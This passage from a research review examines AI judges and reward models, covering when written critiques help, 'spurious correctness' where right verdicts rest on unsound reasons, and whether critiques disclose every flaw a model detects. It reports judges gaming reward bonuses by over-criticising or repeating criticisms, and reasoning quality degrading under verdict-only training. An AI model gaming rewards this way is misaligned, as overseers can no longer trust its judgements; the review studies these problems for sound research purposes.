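| DeepSeek-GRM, one run | 86.0% | 64.7% | 59.8% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 runs | 88.5% | 65.3% | 60.4% | 69.0% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 | 90.4% | 67.2% | 63.2% | 70.3% | 72.8% |

When DeepSeek-GRM is run once, it leads PairRM by 0.9 points on average. The whole lead comes from RMB, and PairRM is more accurate on the other three tests. On questions with verifiable answers, both scalar models beat DeepSeek-GRM even when it uses 32 filtered runs.

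The principles seem to matter. A version trained to write critiques without them averaged 67.5%, 2.4 points lower and below both scalar models.

The size of the gain from repeated runs depends on which single run is used as the baseline. Liu and colleagues report a gain of 4.9 points for 32 filtered runs over a single run with random variation, which averaged 67.9%. A single run that always picks the most likely next word reached 69.9%. The gain over that baseline is 2.9 points, with 1.1 from the 32 runs and 1.8 from the filter.

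### RM-R1

DeepSeek-GRM writes principles even for a mathematics problem, but Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, thought different questions call for different preparation. Their judge first classifies the question as chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes a rubric with a weight for each criterion, explains its choice and compares two answers against the rubric. For reasoning questions, such as mathematics and code, it solves the problem itself and compares the answers with its own solution.

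One example is a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40%, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%, and picked the answer that people had preferred. An earlier version had picked the other answer for its clear, wide-ranging list. RM-R1 marked that answer down partly for including vision loss, which was a mistake because sickle-cell disease can cause it.

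The model first learns to imitate about 8,700 evaluations by stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for correct verdicts, as in DeepSeek-GRM.

The largest RM-R1 models, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.2% and 81.5% on three test sets. The best scalar model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 78.8%. It scored higher than the RM-R1 models on RewardBench (95.1% against about 91%) but much lower on RM-Bench, which contains many mathematics and code questions. The models had different starting points and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing a critique.

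A better test starts every version from the same model, Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct.

| Training | Writes before the verdict? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | No | 77.4% |
| Imitation of stronger models, then verdicts only | No | 77.8% |
| Imitation of stronger models only | Yes | 79.2% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning (RM-R1) | Yes | 81.2% |

Critique-out-Loud left open whether a model that has learned from a stronger model's critiques still needs to write its own. In these results, the model did better when it wrote critiques. The version trained only by imitation beat both versions that gave only a verdict, even though it had seen much less data. The last two points are harder to interpret because no version learned to give only a verdict through reinforcement learning.

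The instructions to write a rubric or a solution account for only part of the gain. On RewardBench, the starting model scored 85.8% when simply prompted. Reinforcement learning without special instructions raised this to 89.5%. Asking for rubrics or solutions added 0.6 points, sorting the questions by type added 0.7, and imitating stronger models before reinforcement learning added another 0.6.

### Training on critiques and bare verdicts together

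A critique can also hinder learning, because only a few words in a long critique state the verdict and most of the training goes into the surrounding text. Wang, Xu and colleagues therefore trained their SFR-Judge models on a mixture of three tasks (*Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, EMNLP 2025).

For the main task, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct wrote 20 evaluations of each example. The researchers paired evaluations that reached the correct verdict with ones that did not, and trained the judge to be more likely to write the first kind and less likely to write the second. This method, direct preference optimization, needs no separate reward model. In the second task, they removed the critiques from the evaluations and trained the judge on the verdicts alone. In the third, the judge saw an evaluation and had to reconstruct the answers it described. The main task made up 70% of the 680,000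 training pairs, and the other two 15% each.

The researchers report that training on verdicts without critiques was important even for judges that wrote critiques when tested. If so, deciding and explaining are partly separate skills.

The SFR-Judge results also show how much a comparison can depend on the tests. Its largest model averaged 84.3% over seven sets of answer pairs, while Skywork-Critic, a judge of the same size that was not trained to explain its decisions, averaged 80.0%. But Skywork-Critic scored higher on three of the seven, including RewardBench and a test of judges' biases (92.5% to 85.0%). More than half of SFR-Judge's lead came from a set that tests detailed criteria and another that allows ties. The two judges also had different training data, so the lead may have little to do with critiques.

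### Reading someone else's critique

There is less evidence on judges that read critiques written by others. An ideal experiment would record a judge's verdict without a critique, then show the judge a sound or unsound one and check whether the verdict improved or worsened.

Wen and colleagues came fairly close to testing this when they repeated, with language models, their experiment on critiques of critiques. The judge read two critiques of the same pair of answers, each critique ending with its own answer, and then decided. The table shows how often the judge was right on difficult questions, depending on whether the critiques had reached the right answer.

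| Critiques the judge read | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 89.8% | 97.1% |
| One right, one wrong | 46.5% | 55.7% |
| Both wrong | 4.8% | 1.6% |

When the critiques agreed with each other, the judges almost always followed them, whether the critiques were right or wrong. When the critiques disagreed, the judges were right only about half the time. The judges seem to have checked little for themselves, which resembles the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found in people.

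Hard questions may also explain the last row. Two critiques are most likely to agree on a wrong answer when the question is especially hard, and the judge might have answered it wrongly anyway. We would need the judge's verdicts without critiques to separate these cases from ones in which the critiques misled it. The table also sorts critiques by their final answer, so a critique counted as right may still contain bad reasoning.

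Across all questions, models rarely improved much on their first answers by critiquing them or by critiquing the critiques. On hard math questions, Qwen's accuracy rose from 31.7% to 34.6% with critiques, 35.2% with critiques of critiques, and 35.9% with one more level of critique. A majority vote among three critiques of critiques, which takes about as much effort as the last level, reached 34.9%.

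Even the first of these gains may be partly an artifact of how the questions were chosen. Wen and colleagues counted a question as difficult if the model had answered it correctly in fewer than seven of ten attempts. Some of these will have been ordinary questions on which the model was unlucky, and it would tend to do better on them in a new attempt with or without a critique.

People did better with the same kind of material. In another part of the study, they judged answers and critiques by Qwen models on mathematics and English questions that the models answered better than people did alone. In ten of 12 comparisons, people were more accurate than the model outputs they read. On the English questions, people were right 34.4% of the time alone and 67.2% of the time after reading two answers by the larger Qwen model, which was right 65.6% of the time. Most of that improvement came from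 seeing the model's answers, and the 1.6-point lead over the model amounts to very few questions.

DeepSeek's meta reward model is the clearest case of a model that reads critiques successfully. It raised average accuracy from 71.0% to 72.8% by choosing which of DeepSeek-GRM's runs to count. Unlike the judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment, it had trained on runs that ended in right and wrong verdicts. It may have learned to spot unsound critiques, but it could also have learned to recognize the better answer and favour runs that chose it.

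### When is a written critique worth the cost?

The positive and negative results differ most clearly in how the judges were trained. Judges that are only prompted often become less accurate when they write an explanation, and the consistent gains come from models trained with rewards for correct verdicts after written reasoning. These models also learned from many labelled examples, so a fair test compares them with models trained on the same labels to give only a verdict. Of the studies here, RM-R1 comes closest to that test, and it reports a difference of about four points.

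The type of task matters too, but writing an explanation doesn't always help on reasoning problems. In the tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, explanations lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions from 81.9% to 70.2% when it scored answers separately, but raised it from 64.6% to 78.3% when it chose between two. The content of the writing may matter more. DeepSeek-GRM, which wrote principles, did worse than scalar models on questions with verifiable answers. One RM-R1 model, which solved the problems first, reached 91.8% on RM-Bench's mathematics questions, compared with 73% for the best earlier model. However, that RM-R1 model was built from a model already trained on many reasoning examples, and a judge that can't solve a problem may gain nothing from trying.

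Stronger models sometimes benefit less from explanations and sometimes more. Without additional training, explanations helped GPT-4o less than smaller models when choosing between answers, and hurt it less when scoring them. But Chen and colleagues found that RM-R1's training helped larger models more, perhaps because they could already reason better.

The advantage of written reasoning looks smaller when the alternative gets the same computation. An RM-R1 model with 14 billion parameters averaged 77.8%, almost the same as the 77.4% of a 32-billion-parameter model that gave only verdicts. Which of the two uses less computation depends on how much the smaller one writes. On RewardBench, 32 runs of DeepSeek-GRM roughly matched a single run of a much larger model, but the larger model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each word, so the 32 runs may well take more computation.

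Repeating a judgement can be worthwhile if the judge is cheap. In Lail and Markham's study, eight scores from GPT-5.4 mini cost 1.2 times as much as one score from GPT-5.4 and raised accuracy from 71.7% to 79.2%. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three scores. A developer deciding whether to pay for a longer critique could first try a few short judgements from a smaller model.

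## Can a correct verdict rest on an unsound critique?

Reinforcement learning rewarded DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 for correct verdicts, regardless of what their critiques contained. With only two answers to choose from, a judge model can often earn that reward by luck. Suppose it finds the real difference between the answers in 60 of 100 pairs and guesses in the other 40. It will be right about 80 times, but about 20 of those correct verdicts, a quarter of the total, will come with unsound critiques, and training will reward them as much as the other 60.

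In mathematics, a bad argument seldom leads to the right answer, but a model can choose the better of two answers and still give a flawed critique. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, on 500 mathematics problems, models hardly ever reached a correct answer through an invalid solution. When the task was to choose between two answers, flawed critiques accompanied 26.1% of correct choices by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% by a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. Wrong choices almost always came with flawed critiques.

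### Measuring spurious correctness

The term "spurious correctness" comes from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's example, a user froze during a presentation and feels terrible. The judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but its stated reason is that the sympathetic reply uses bullet points.

To measure the problem, the researchers needed a reference critique for every pair. The HelpSteer3 test set includes written comments from human reviewers, which Gemini 3 Pro merged into a single critique. RewardBench 2 and the human-preference part of PPE have only labels, so the researchers told Gemini which answer had won and asked it to explain why. Gemini then picked out the decisive reasons in each reference and checked whether the judge's critique had identified them. The rate of spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts that fail this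 check.

| Judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, RewardBench 2 | Spurious, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 12.4% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 79.9% | 12.5% | 5.1% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5, chat version | 77.5% | 20.5% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
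| RM-R1 32B (Qwen) | 75.1% | 32.9% | 18.3% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| RRM 32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |

The judges' accuracy on HelpSteer3 varies by less than six points, while their rates of spurious correctness differ by a factor of ten. Gemini 3 Pro's rates are probably too low, since it wrote the references and graded itself. Models that reasoned before answering usually had lower rates, but DeepSeek V3.2's rate on HelpSteer3 was higher with reasoning (29.5%) than without it (24.9%).

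Guessing can't account for all of this. If a judge as accurate as RRM 32B either reached the correct verdict through a sound critique or guessed, its rate would be about 34%, but RRM 32B's was 59%. RRM 32B must often have relied on features that tend to accompany better answers, or on good reasons missing from the reference.

The rates also depend heavily on the method. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3, Lai and colleagues report a rate of 12.4%, while Wang, Wang and colleagues report 26.1%. The second study required closer overlap with the human reviewers' main arguments.

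Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how many of the human reviewers' reasons a model finds. They took 1,000 examples from HelpSteer3 and had GPT-5 split the reviewers' comments into separate reasons, an average of 4.4 per example. Each model tested listed its own reasons, usually five, and then gave a verdict. Another model matched the two lists, scoring each match from 0 to 1 and using each reason only once, so that one broad complaint could not count several times.

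One task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The OpenAI models o3 and o3-mini both chose the answer that people preferred. o3's critique correctly faulted the other answer for exceeding the limit and never naming the game, and it matched three of the four reasons people gave. o3-mini's critique matched none of those reasons and praised the winning answer for its emoji and for stating that its advertisements were under 100 characters.

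Across all the examples, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3 but found little more than half as many of the human reviewers' reasons. The best of the 19 models found about 40% of them. A model gets no credit for a real flaw that the reviewers missed, so a low score doesn't show that its own reasons were wrong. The paper calls a right verdict for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but its experiments don't test whether the models intend to deceive.

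### Critiques after verdict-only training

If training rewards correct verdicts that rest on unsound critiques, critiques may get worse while accuracy improves. Lai and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen3 14B on verdicts alone. Its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its rate of spurious correctness rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. On each of the other two test sets, that rate rose by about nine points. A smaller model, Qwen3 8B, changed much less, and its rate on HelpSteer3 fell slightly.

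Wang, Liu and colleagues found a similar decline. After verdict-only training, their model found 21% of the reasons humans gave instead of 25%, and 17% instead of 24% on a separate set of creative writing. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. They argue that careful checking takes more effort than relying on simpler cues and earns the reward only slightly more often.

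### Rewarding the reasons as well

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* addresses this problem by multiplying two scores. The first is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The second, average precision, rises when the model finds more of the human reasons and lists them early. Suppose people gave four reasons and the model gives three, of which the first and third match. The share of the model's reasons that match is 1 after the first reason and 2/3 after the third. Average precision adds these shares and divides by the number of human reasons, giving (1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. If the first two had matched instead, it would be (1 + 1) / 4, or 0.5.

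Because the scores for the verdict and the reasons are multiplied, the model gets no reward for a correct verdict with no matching reasons, or for good reasons with the wrong verdict. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the model began giving verdicts that contradicted its own critiques.

With the same data and starting models, the combined reward gave higher accuracy than verdict-only training. A 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 83.6% to 86.7% on RM-Bench and from 70.0% to 79.1% on JudgeBench. A 30-billion-parameter model gained 2.2 and 6.3 points, respectively. The trained model found 37% of the reasons people gave on HelpSteer3, but only 25% on creative writing, barely more than before training.

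R-Align uses a simpler rule. The judge earns a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct and a second model accepts its reasoning, and 0 otherwise. Gemini 3 Pro was too expensive to grade every attempt during training, so Lai and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, instead. Compared with verdict-only training, R-Align lowered the 14B model's rate of spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 from 46.9% to 29.2% and raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 88.1% to 92.0%.

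The distillation objection applies here too. Gemini wrote the reference critiques used in training and also graded the finished judge, so R-Align may partly teach a model to write critiques like Gemini's. The gain on RewardBench 2 does not depend on Gemini's grading, but some of it may come from knowledge in Gemini's critiques that the verdict-only model was not trained on.

### When most pairs have no human critique

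Human critiques are expensive, and most preference datasets contain only labels. Wang, Wang and colleagues had human critiques for about 36,000 of their 164,000 pairs. Their method, RM-NLHF, gives a correct verdict a reward of 1, plus a bonus if the critique's main arguments sufficiently match those in the human critique. A second model, MetaRM, predicts the reward for pairs without human critiques. It learns from the pairs that have them and keeps learning as the judge changes.

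In an early test, giving the bonus only where human critiques existed worked worse than giving no bonus, possibly because the judge then received two inconsistent kinds of reward.

The judge also learned to exploit the bonus. When the researchers rewarded it for covering the human arguments, it wrote far too many criticisms. They switched to a score that also counts precision, but in long training runs the judge began repeating the same criticism. They then told the grader to check for repetition first.

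In the final comparison, RM-NLHF raised a 7B judge's average accuracy on seven test sets from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, which doesn't match the seven scores in its table.)

### EnGRICH

The bonus in RM-NLHF is a single number, so it can't show what the judge missed. EnGRICH, a method from Li and colleagues, is designed to keep that information by using two helper models during training. The first lists up to five key points that a good critique of a question's two answers should cover. The second labels each point as matched, missing or misstated in the judge's critique.

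If m points are matched, u are missing and e are misstated, precision is m / (m + e) and recall is m / (m + u + e). Combining them in the usual way gives

key-point score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique with three matched points, one missing and one misstated scores 6 / (6 + 1 + 2), or about 0.67. If it had left out the misstated point, it would score 6 / (6 + 2), or 0.75, so omitting a point lowers the score less than misstating it.

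The judge receives −1 for a badly formatted evaluation and 0 for a wrong verdict. For a correct verdict it receives 1 plus half the key-point score, which comes to about 1.33 in the example. If wrong verdicts also received the key-point credit, the judge might learn to collect key points without drawing the right conclusion from them. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested giving their own bonus to wrong verdicts too. This lowered average accuracy by about half a point, and critique quality stopped improving or declined late in training.

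Unlike R-Align, EnGRICH gives a correct verdict a reward of at least 1 even when the critique is poor. But training compares eight evaluations of the same pair and favours those that score above the group's average. If all eight verdicts are correct, the judge would learn nothing from a reward based only on the verdict, but with the key-point score, training still favours the better critiques.

If all eight verdicts are wrong, every reward is 0 and there is again nothing to learn. EnGRICH then picks one of the eight critiques, shows the judge the key points and their labels, and asks for a new evaluation without revealing the right verdict. If the new verdict is correct, the new evaluation replaces the old one, and the judge learns from it as if it had written it without help. This step can reintroduce luck, because the judge can get the verdict right just by switching sides, and EnGRICH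 does not require the new critique to be better.

The training data consisted of 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 pairs with only labels, covering subjects such as mathematics, code, safety and writing. Another model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned the human critiques into lists of key points, and the first helper learned to write similar lists without seeing the critiques. It then continued training alongside the judge. Its reward was higher when critiques with correct verdicts scored better against its lists and, where human critiques existed, when ranking critiques by its lists gave the same order as ranking them by the human key points. The finished judge works without either helper.

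The table shows average accuracy over seven test sets.

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Method of *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

EnGRICH beat verdict-only training on all seven test sets with both models, by about three points on average. The smaller model's largest gains were on instruction-following (6.4 points) and on one of the two writing tests (5.1 points).

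The two earlier methods did not clearly improve on verdict-only training here, although both had done so in their developers' tests. Only RM-NLHF with the smaller model scored higher, by 0.3 points, and the other three results were slightly lower. The method from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* was at a disadvantage because it needs human critiques and could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 pairs. RM-NLHF did not have this disadvantage, since it trained on all of them. Another group still needs to confirm EnGRICH's lead.

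Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. In the next table, a critique counts as unsound if GPT-5.5 judged that its main arguments matched the human ones too poorly. The rates of unsound critiques cover only correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, and the accuracy figures are averages of the published scores.

| Version | Qwen3 4B, accuracy | Qwen3 4B, unsound | Gemma 3 12B, accuracy | Gemma 3 12B, unsound |
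|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EnGRICH | 69.2% | 28.1% | 70.3% | 17.1% |
| No key-point score in the reward | 66.9% | 34.2% | 68.2% | 25.8% |
| No second attempt after eight failures | 68.3% | 30.5% | 69.3% | 19.9% |
| Key-point writer stops learning early | 66.2% | 33.9% | 66.7% | 23.0% |
| Only verdicts rewarded on the 48,000 pairs | 67.2% | 32.7% | 67.4% | 22.1% |

Removing the key-point score harmed the critiques most. Stopping the key-point writer's training early reduced accuracy most, and the Gemma judge then did slightly worse than with verdict-only training. So learning key points from 12,000 human critiques was not enough by itself. The later training relies mostly on verdict labels, which could teach the writer to list superficial points that happen to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. However, the lists became more accurate during this stage, as judged by GPT-5.5.

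Increasing the number of human critiques in steps from zero to 12,000, while using all 60,000 labels throughout, improved both accuracy and critique quality.

### Effects on the models that these judges train

A better judge is mainly useful if training with it leads to better answers. Lai and colleagues trained the same language model separately with two judges of nearly equal accuracy, Qwen3 14B and RRM 32B, of which RRM 32B had more spurious correctness. Both judges gave the model steadily higher rewards. On independent tests, however, the model kept improving with Qwen3 14B but got much worse with RRM 32B.

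All four studies also trained language models, some with their improved judges and others with judges that had learned from verdicts alone. The table covers the three studies that scored each trained model separately.

| Study | Test of the trained model | Before training | Verdict-only judge | Judge also trained on reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, 8B judge | Average of eight tests | 53.9 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
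| Lai and colleagues, 14B judge | Average of eight tests | 53.9 | 59.4 | 61.7 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | 12.6 | 19.1 | 21.2 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Arena-Hard, creative writing | 41.1 | 62.0 | 69.1 |
| Li and colleagues | IFEval | 84.8 | 83.7 | 87.1 |
| Li and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2 | 39.6 | 40.5 | 42.8 |
| Li and colleagues | Arena-Hard, creative writing | 15.2 | 19.2 | 21.4 |

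Most of the gains are two or three points, but the gain in creative writing is seven. Creative writing prompts often contain requirements, such as a word limit, that a careless judge may not check. The IFEval result is especially useful because IFEval tests whether answers follow precise instructions, without relying on another model's judgment.

Wang, Wang and colleagues instead compared their two trained models directly. On average across four AI judges, the model trained with RM-NLHF won 52.3% of comparisons and the model trained with a verdict-only judge won 39.4%. The RM-NLHF model's answers were also shorter, so length does not explain its higher win rate.

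They also used both judges to pick the best of eight answers. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems scored by running the code, the language model alone solved 77.1%. This rose to 86.0% when the RM-NLHF judge picked the answers and fell to 75.0% when the verdict-only judge did. In mathematics, the RM-NLHF judge led by only 1.6 points.

Lai and colleagues argue that the soundness of a judge's critiques predicts its usefulness far better than its accuracy does. On HelpSteer3, the share of pairs for which a judge gave both a correct verdict and sound reasons correlated at 0.95 with the performance of the model trained with that judge, compared with 0.37 for accuracy. But they had only seven judges, and much of the difference comes from one of them, RRM 32B. Without it, the correlations calculated from the published scores are about 0.90 and 0.81.

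### Checking the graders

In all four studies, a language model decides whether a critique is sound, and that model could miss the same errors as the judges it grades. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this by labelling 49 critiques by hand. When Gemini 2.5 Pro assessed the critiques directly, it agreed with the human labels 73% of the time. When it compared their main arguments with those in human critiques, it agreed 92% of the time. For GPT-5 mini, the cheaper grader they used in training, agreement rose from 49% to 86%. Grading seems much more reliable when the grader has a human critique to compare against.

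Lai and colleagues had people repeat Gemini 3 Pro's grading of 53 critiques, all written by Qwen3 14B. Gemini's agreement with them was 0.90 by F1 score, which combines precision and recall. But the people were also checking critiques against the reference, so the test shows only that Gemini can compare two texts, and the reference itself could be wrong. This is a particular concern for PPE and RewardBench 2, because Gemini had to justify a given winner. If there was no important difference, it was told to explain the choice by minor ones such as tone or formatting. A judge that gave a different but equally good reason could then count as spuriously correct.

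Wang, Liu and colleagues inspected 93 of the lists GPT-5 made from human comments and found them faithful. They also showed that two different grader models gave almost identical scores, but both could be wrong. Li and colleagues do not report comparing GPT-5.5's grades with people's.

People also disagree with one another. For their creative-writing set, Wang, Liu and colleagues had three annotators assess each of 350 examples and dropped 143 because the annotators disagreed. None of the studies reports how often one reviewer's reasons match another's. Without that figure, we can't tell how far a model that finds 40% of the human reasons falls short of what a careful person would find.

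## Do critiques say everything a model can detect?

A critique can be sound and still leave out a flaw that the model detected. Saunders and colleagues looked for this in 2022, using the same kind of model that had helped raters criticize summaries. The model could also answer yes or no when asked whether an answer had any flaws. The probability it gave to "yes" served as a detection score, which didn't require the model to explain the flaw.

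The researchers compared three abilities: generating an answer (G), detecting that an answer is flawed (D) and describing the flaw (C). Because they trained one model on all three tasks, they expected any information about a mistake that it could use in one task to be available in the others. If the model does better at D than at C, it may be detecting flaws that it can't or doesn't describe.

### One scale for three abilities

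An answer, a probability and a critique have no common unit, so the researchers treated detection and description as two ways of choosing between answers. G is the average quality of a single answer. For D, the model writes two answers and keeps the one with the lower detection score. For C, the model critiques both answers, a person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the answer with the less severe flaw is kept. In the artificial tasks, a program judges the critiques instead of a person.

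Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. If it answers each question twice, both answers will be right 36% of the time, both wrong 16% of the time, and exactly one right 48% of the time. Choosing between the answers affects accuracy only in the last group. If choosing by detection score finds the right answer in 80% of those pairs, overall accuracy rises to 74.4%. If choosing by critique finds it in 70%, accuracy rises to 69.6%, which is 4.8 points lower. Even a perfect selector would reach only 84%.

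Both answers respond to the same question, so a detector gains nothing by recognizing that some questions are harder than others.

| Task | What a critique had to identify | Better at choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Any flaw in the summary | Detection |
| Logical formulas (3-SAT) | A clause that fails | Detection |
| Adding six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Description |
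| Reading comprehension | A wrongly answered question and its correct answer | Description |

(The paper's appendix adds a task in which description also won, putting words in alphabetical order.)

Detection and description both did better than a single answer, except where a model could not do the task at all. On summaries, detection's lead over description stayed about the same across five increasingly capable models. On the artificial tasks, the lead showed no consistent trend.

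### Why description sometimes won

Description had an advantage because a checker that knew more than the model judged the critiques. For example, if one of two sums is wrong, the program rejects any critique of the right sum, since no valid one exists. If the model names the wrong digit in the other sum half the time, C picks the right answer in those cases and in half of the rest, for an accuracy of 75%. The model can achieve this without being able to tell which sum is wrong, while a detector that couldn't tell would be right 50% of the time.

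Saunders and colleagues regard this as a benefit of having a person in the loop, and expect it to be small for very capable models. But because of it, the wins for description don't show that the model could describe more than it detected. A fairer test would replace the program's check with the model's own estimate of whether its critique is valid. Saunders and colleagues suspected that detection would then win on these tasks too, but did not run the test.

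On summaries, people who chose between answers using the model's critiques did worse than the model's own detection score, even though the critiques had an advantage in the comparison. Showing the person eight critiques of each answer instead of one improved the choice, but it still seemed to be worse than choosing by the detection score.

The detector may also have used clues that no critique should mention. The researchers suggest that it could predict flaws from a particular contractor's writing style if that contractor's answers tended to have them, which would explain part of detection's lead over critiques. Human judgements were also the standard for summaries, and people missed many flaws in the same kind of text. Finally, the model had only learned to imitate human critiques, so it was unlikely to write one that no contractor would have written.

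### A two-step debate

Saunders and colleagues also tested what happens when nobody checks the critiques. In their test, which imitates a simple two-step debate, a model answers a question and then produces a critique. The answer counts as good only if the critique is unhelpful.

The experiment used pairs of summaries, one honest and one deliberately flawed. The largest model wrote several critiques of each summary and estimated how helpful each critique was. The method then chose the summary whose highest-scoring critique had the lower score. It picked the honest summary more often as the number of critiques grew, but it never did as well as the plain detection score and seemed to be levelling off below it.

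The helpfulness score may be part of the problem, because a critique can be helpful without being important. One summary in the paper's samples, about Mike Pompeo's view of human rights, used "principals" where it meant "principles". All five critiques shown for that summary are about this word, and the model gave the best of them a score of 0.73 out of 1. An honest summary with a spelling mistake could therefore look worse than a misleading one whose flaw is harder to explain. The researchers thought a model trained to estimate severity would do better.

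They also point out that the task may have favoured direct detection, because the raters' mistakes could have been mostly random rather than shared. Shared mistakes could matter more on harder tasks. For instance, if nobody knows about a common security vulnerability, a detector can't learn to flag it from labels. A programmer might still learn of it from a critique and then confirm it.

### A detector can miss what a critic finds

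McAleese and colleagues also examined this question while developing CriticGPT. They trained separate detectors to tell whether a contractor had inserted a bug into a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

This selection includes only the detector's worst failures, so it makes the detector look bad. Even so, the result shows that a detection score doesn't set an upper limit on what a model can find. The gap between D and C is the difference between the results of two imperfect ways of drawing out a model's knowledge, and either may miss things the other reveals. McAleese and colleagues drew a similar conclusion and left studying the gap to future work.

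### Scoring the critiques themselves

Measuring C requires a way to tell a good critique from a bad one. Researchers can judge a critique by the revision it leads to, or by how many human reasons it covers, as EnGRICH's key-point score does. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead grades the text of a critique against a reference.

CriticEval tests four abilities: giving feedback on one answer, comparing two answers, correcting an answer, and judging someone else's feedback. Its nine tasks cover translation, summarizing, question answering, general chat, avoiding harmful replies, two types of mathematics and two of coding. GPT-4 drafted the reference critiques, and people reviewed and revised them. GPT-4 grades each new critique from 1 to 10, with the reference critique's score fixed at 8.

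When GPT-4 judged feedback with a reference, its scores correlated at 0.66 with people's scores, compared with 0.47 without one. The average for human judges was 0.79.

The models tested date from 2023 and early 2024, so their ranking is out of date, but the pattern of difficulty is still informative. Their feedback averaged 4.9 on the five language tasks and 3.2 on mathematics and code. It also scored slightly lower on high-quality answers (4.7) than on low-quality ones (5.1). Nearly half the errors in the high-quality answers were subtle, compared with 9% in the low-quality ones. GPT-4 Turbo's own feedback scored 7.8, but that may be too high because the references started as its drafts.

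CriticEval found that missed errors were among the most common faults in the models' feedback. It can't show whether the models failed to detect these errors or detected them but left them out, because the feedback looks the same in both cases.

Human ratings are also an imperfect standard for critiques. In Saunders and colleagues' study, raters agreed about 75% of the time when comparing critiques, no more often than when comparing answers. If two raters share a standard and make independent mistakes, 75% agreement means each follows it about 85% of the time.

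This weakens the argument that critiques are easier to judge than answers, but doesn't refute it. When two critiques are both valid, raters may still disagree about which matters more. McAleese and colleagues also found that raters agree more when they have a known bug to look for, and a reference critique gives a grader similar help.

### Newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the full comparison between detecting and describing in newer models, though several have measured parts of it.

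Some studies compare a model's verdict with its stated reason. *Beyond True or False* (2026) tested ten models on code with security vulnerabilities. Leading models such as Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had F1 scores of around 60–65% for detection. Their scores fell to between 29% and 50% when a correct verdict on vulnerable code counted only if the reasoning was also sound.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) asked models to monitor step-by-step reasoning and name the first wrong step. They missed 38.3% of the flawed examples. When the researchers supplied the answer, the monitors missed only 16.5%, but they more often pointed to a step after the real error. The share in which they named the right step rose only from about 26% to 38%, as calculated from the published rates. Knowing that something had gone wrong helped them much less in finding where. (Adjacent steps were often both defensible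 as the first error, so exact location is a strict test.)

In both studies, a model can't score higher on describing problems than on detecting them, because a correct reason counts only if the model has also flagged the problem. Part of the gap between the two scores may come from lucky guesses rather than knowledge the model left out of its critique.

Other results on code are more favourable. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), people scored four models' explanations 1.84 to 1.94 out of 2 on average, and models that detected more also tended to explain better. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test on hardware designs, found that most explanations of correctly flagged bugs named the real defect. In one exception, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged a module with a faulty reset but attributed the bug to a legal piece of code and never mentioned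 the reset.

A model can also cite the sentence containing an error without detecting the error. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, separately showed 15 models the two medical notes in each pair, which differed only in one sentence that was correct in one note and incorrect in the other. Many models flagged both notes as containing an error, and in most of those cases they had cited the incorrect sentence as evidence in the flawed note. Anyone who read only the response to the flawed note would have credited the model with finding the error. Thirteen of the 15 models did worse than random guessing at classifying both notes in a pair correctly.

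### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs of what a model detects in its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the right judgement from these numbers. If the probe is more accurate than the model's own verdict, the activations contain usable information that the verdict doesn't reflect.

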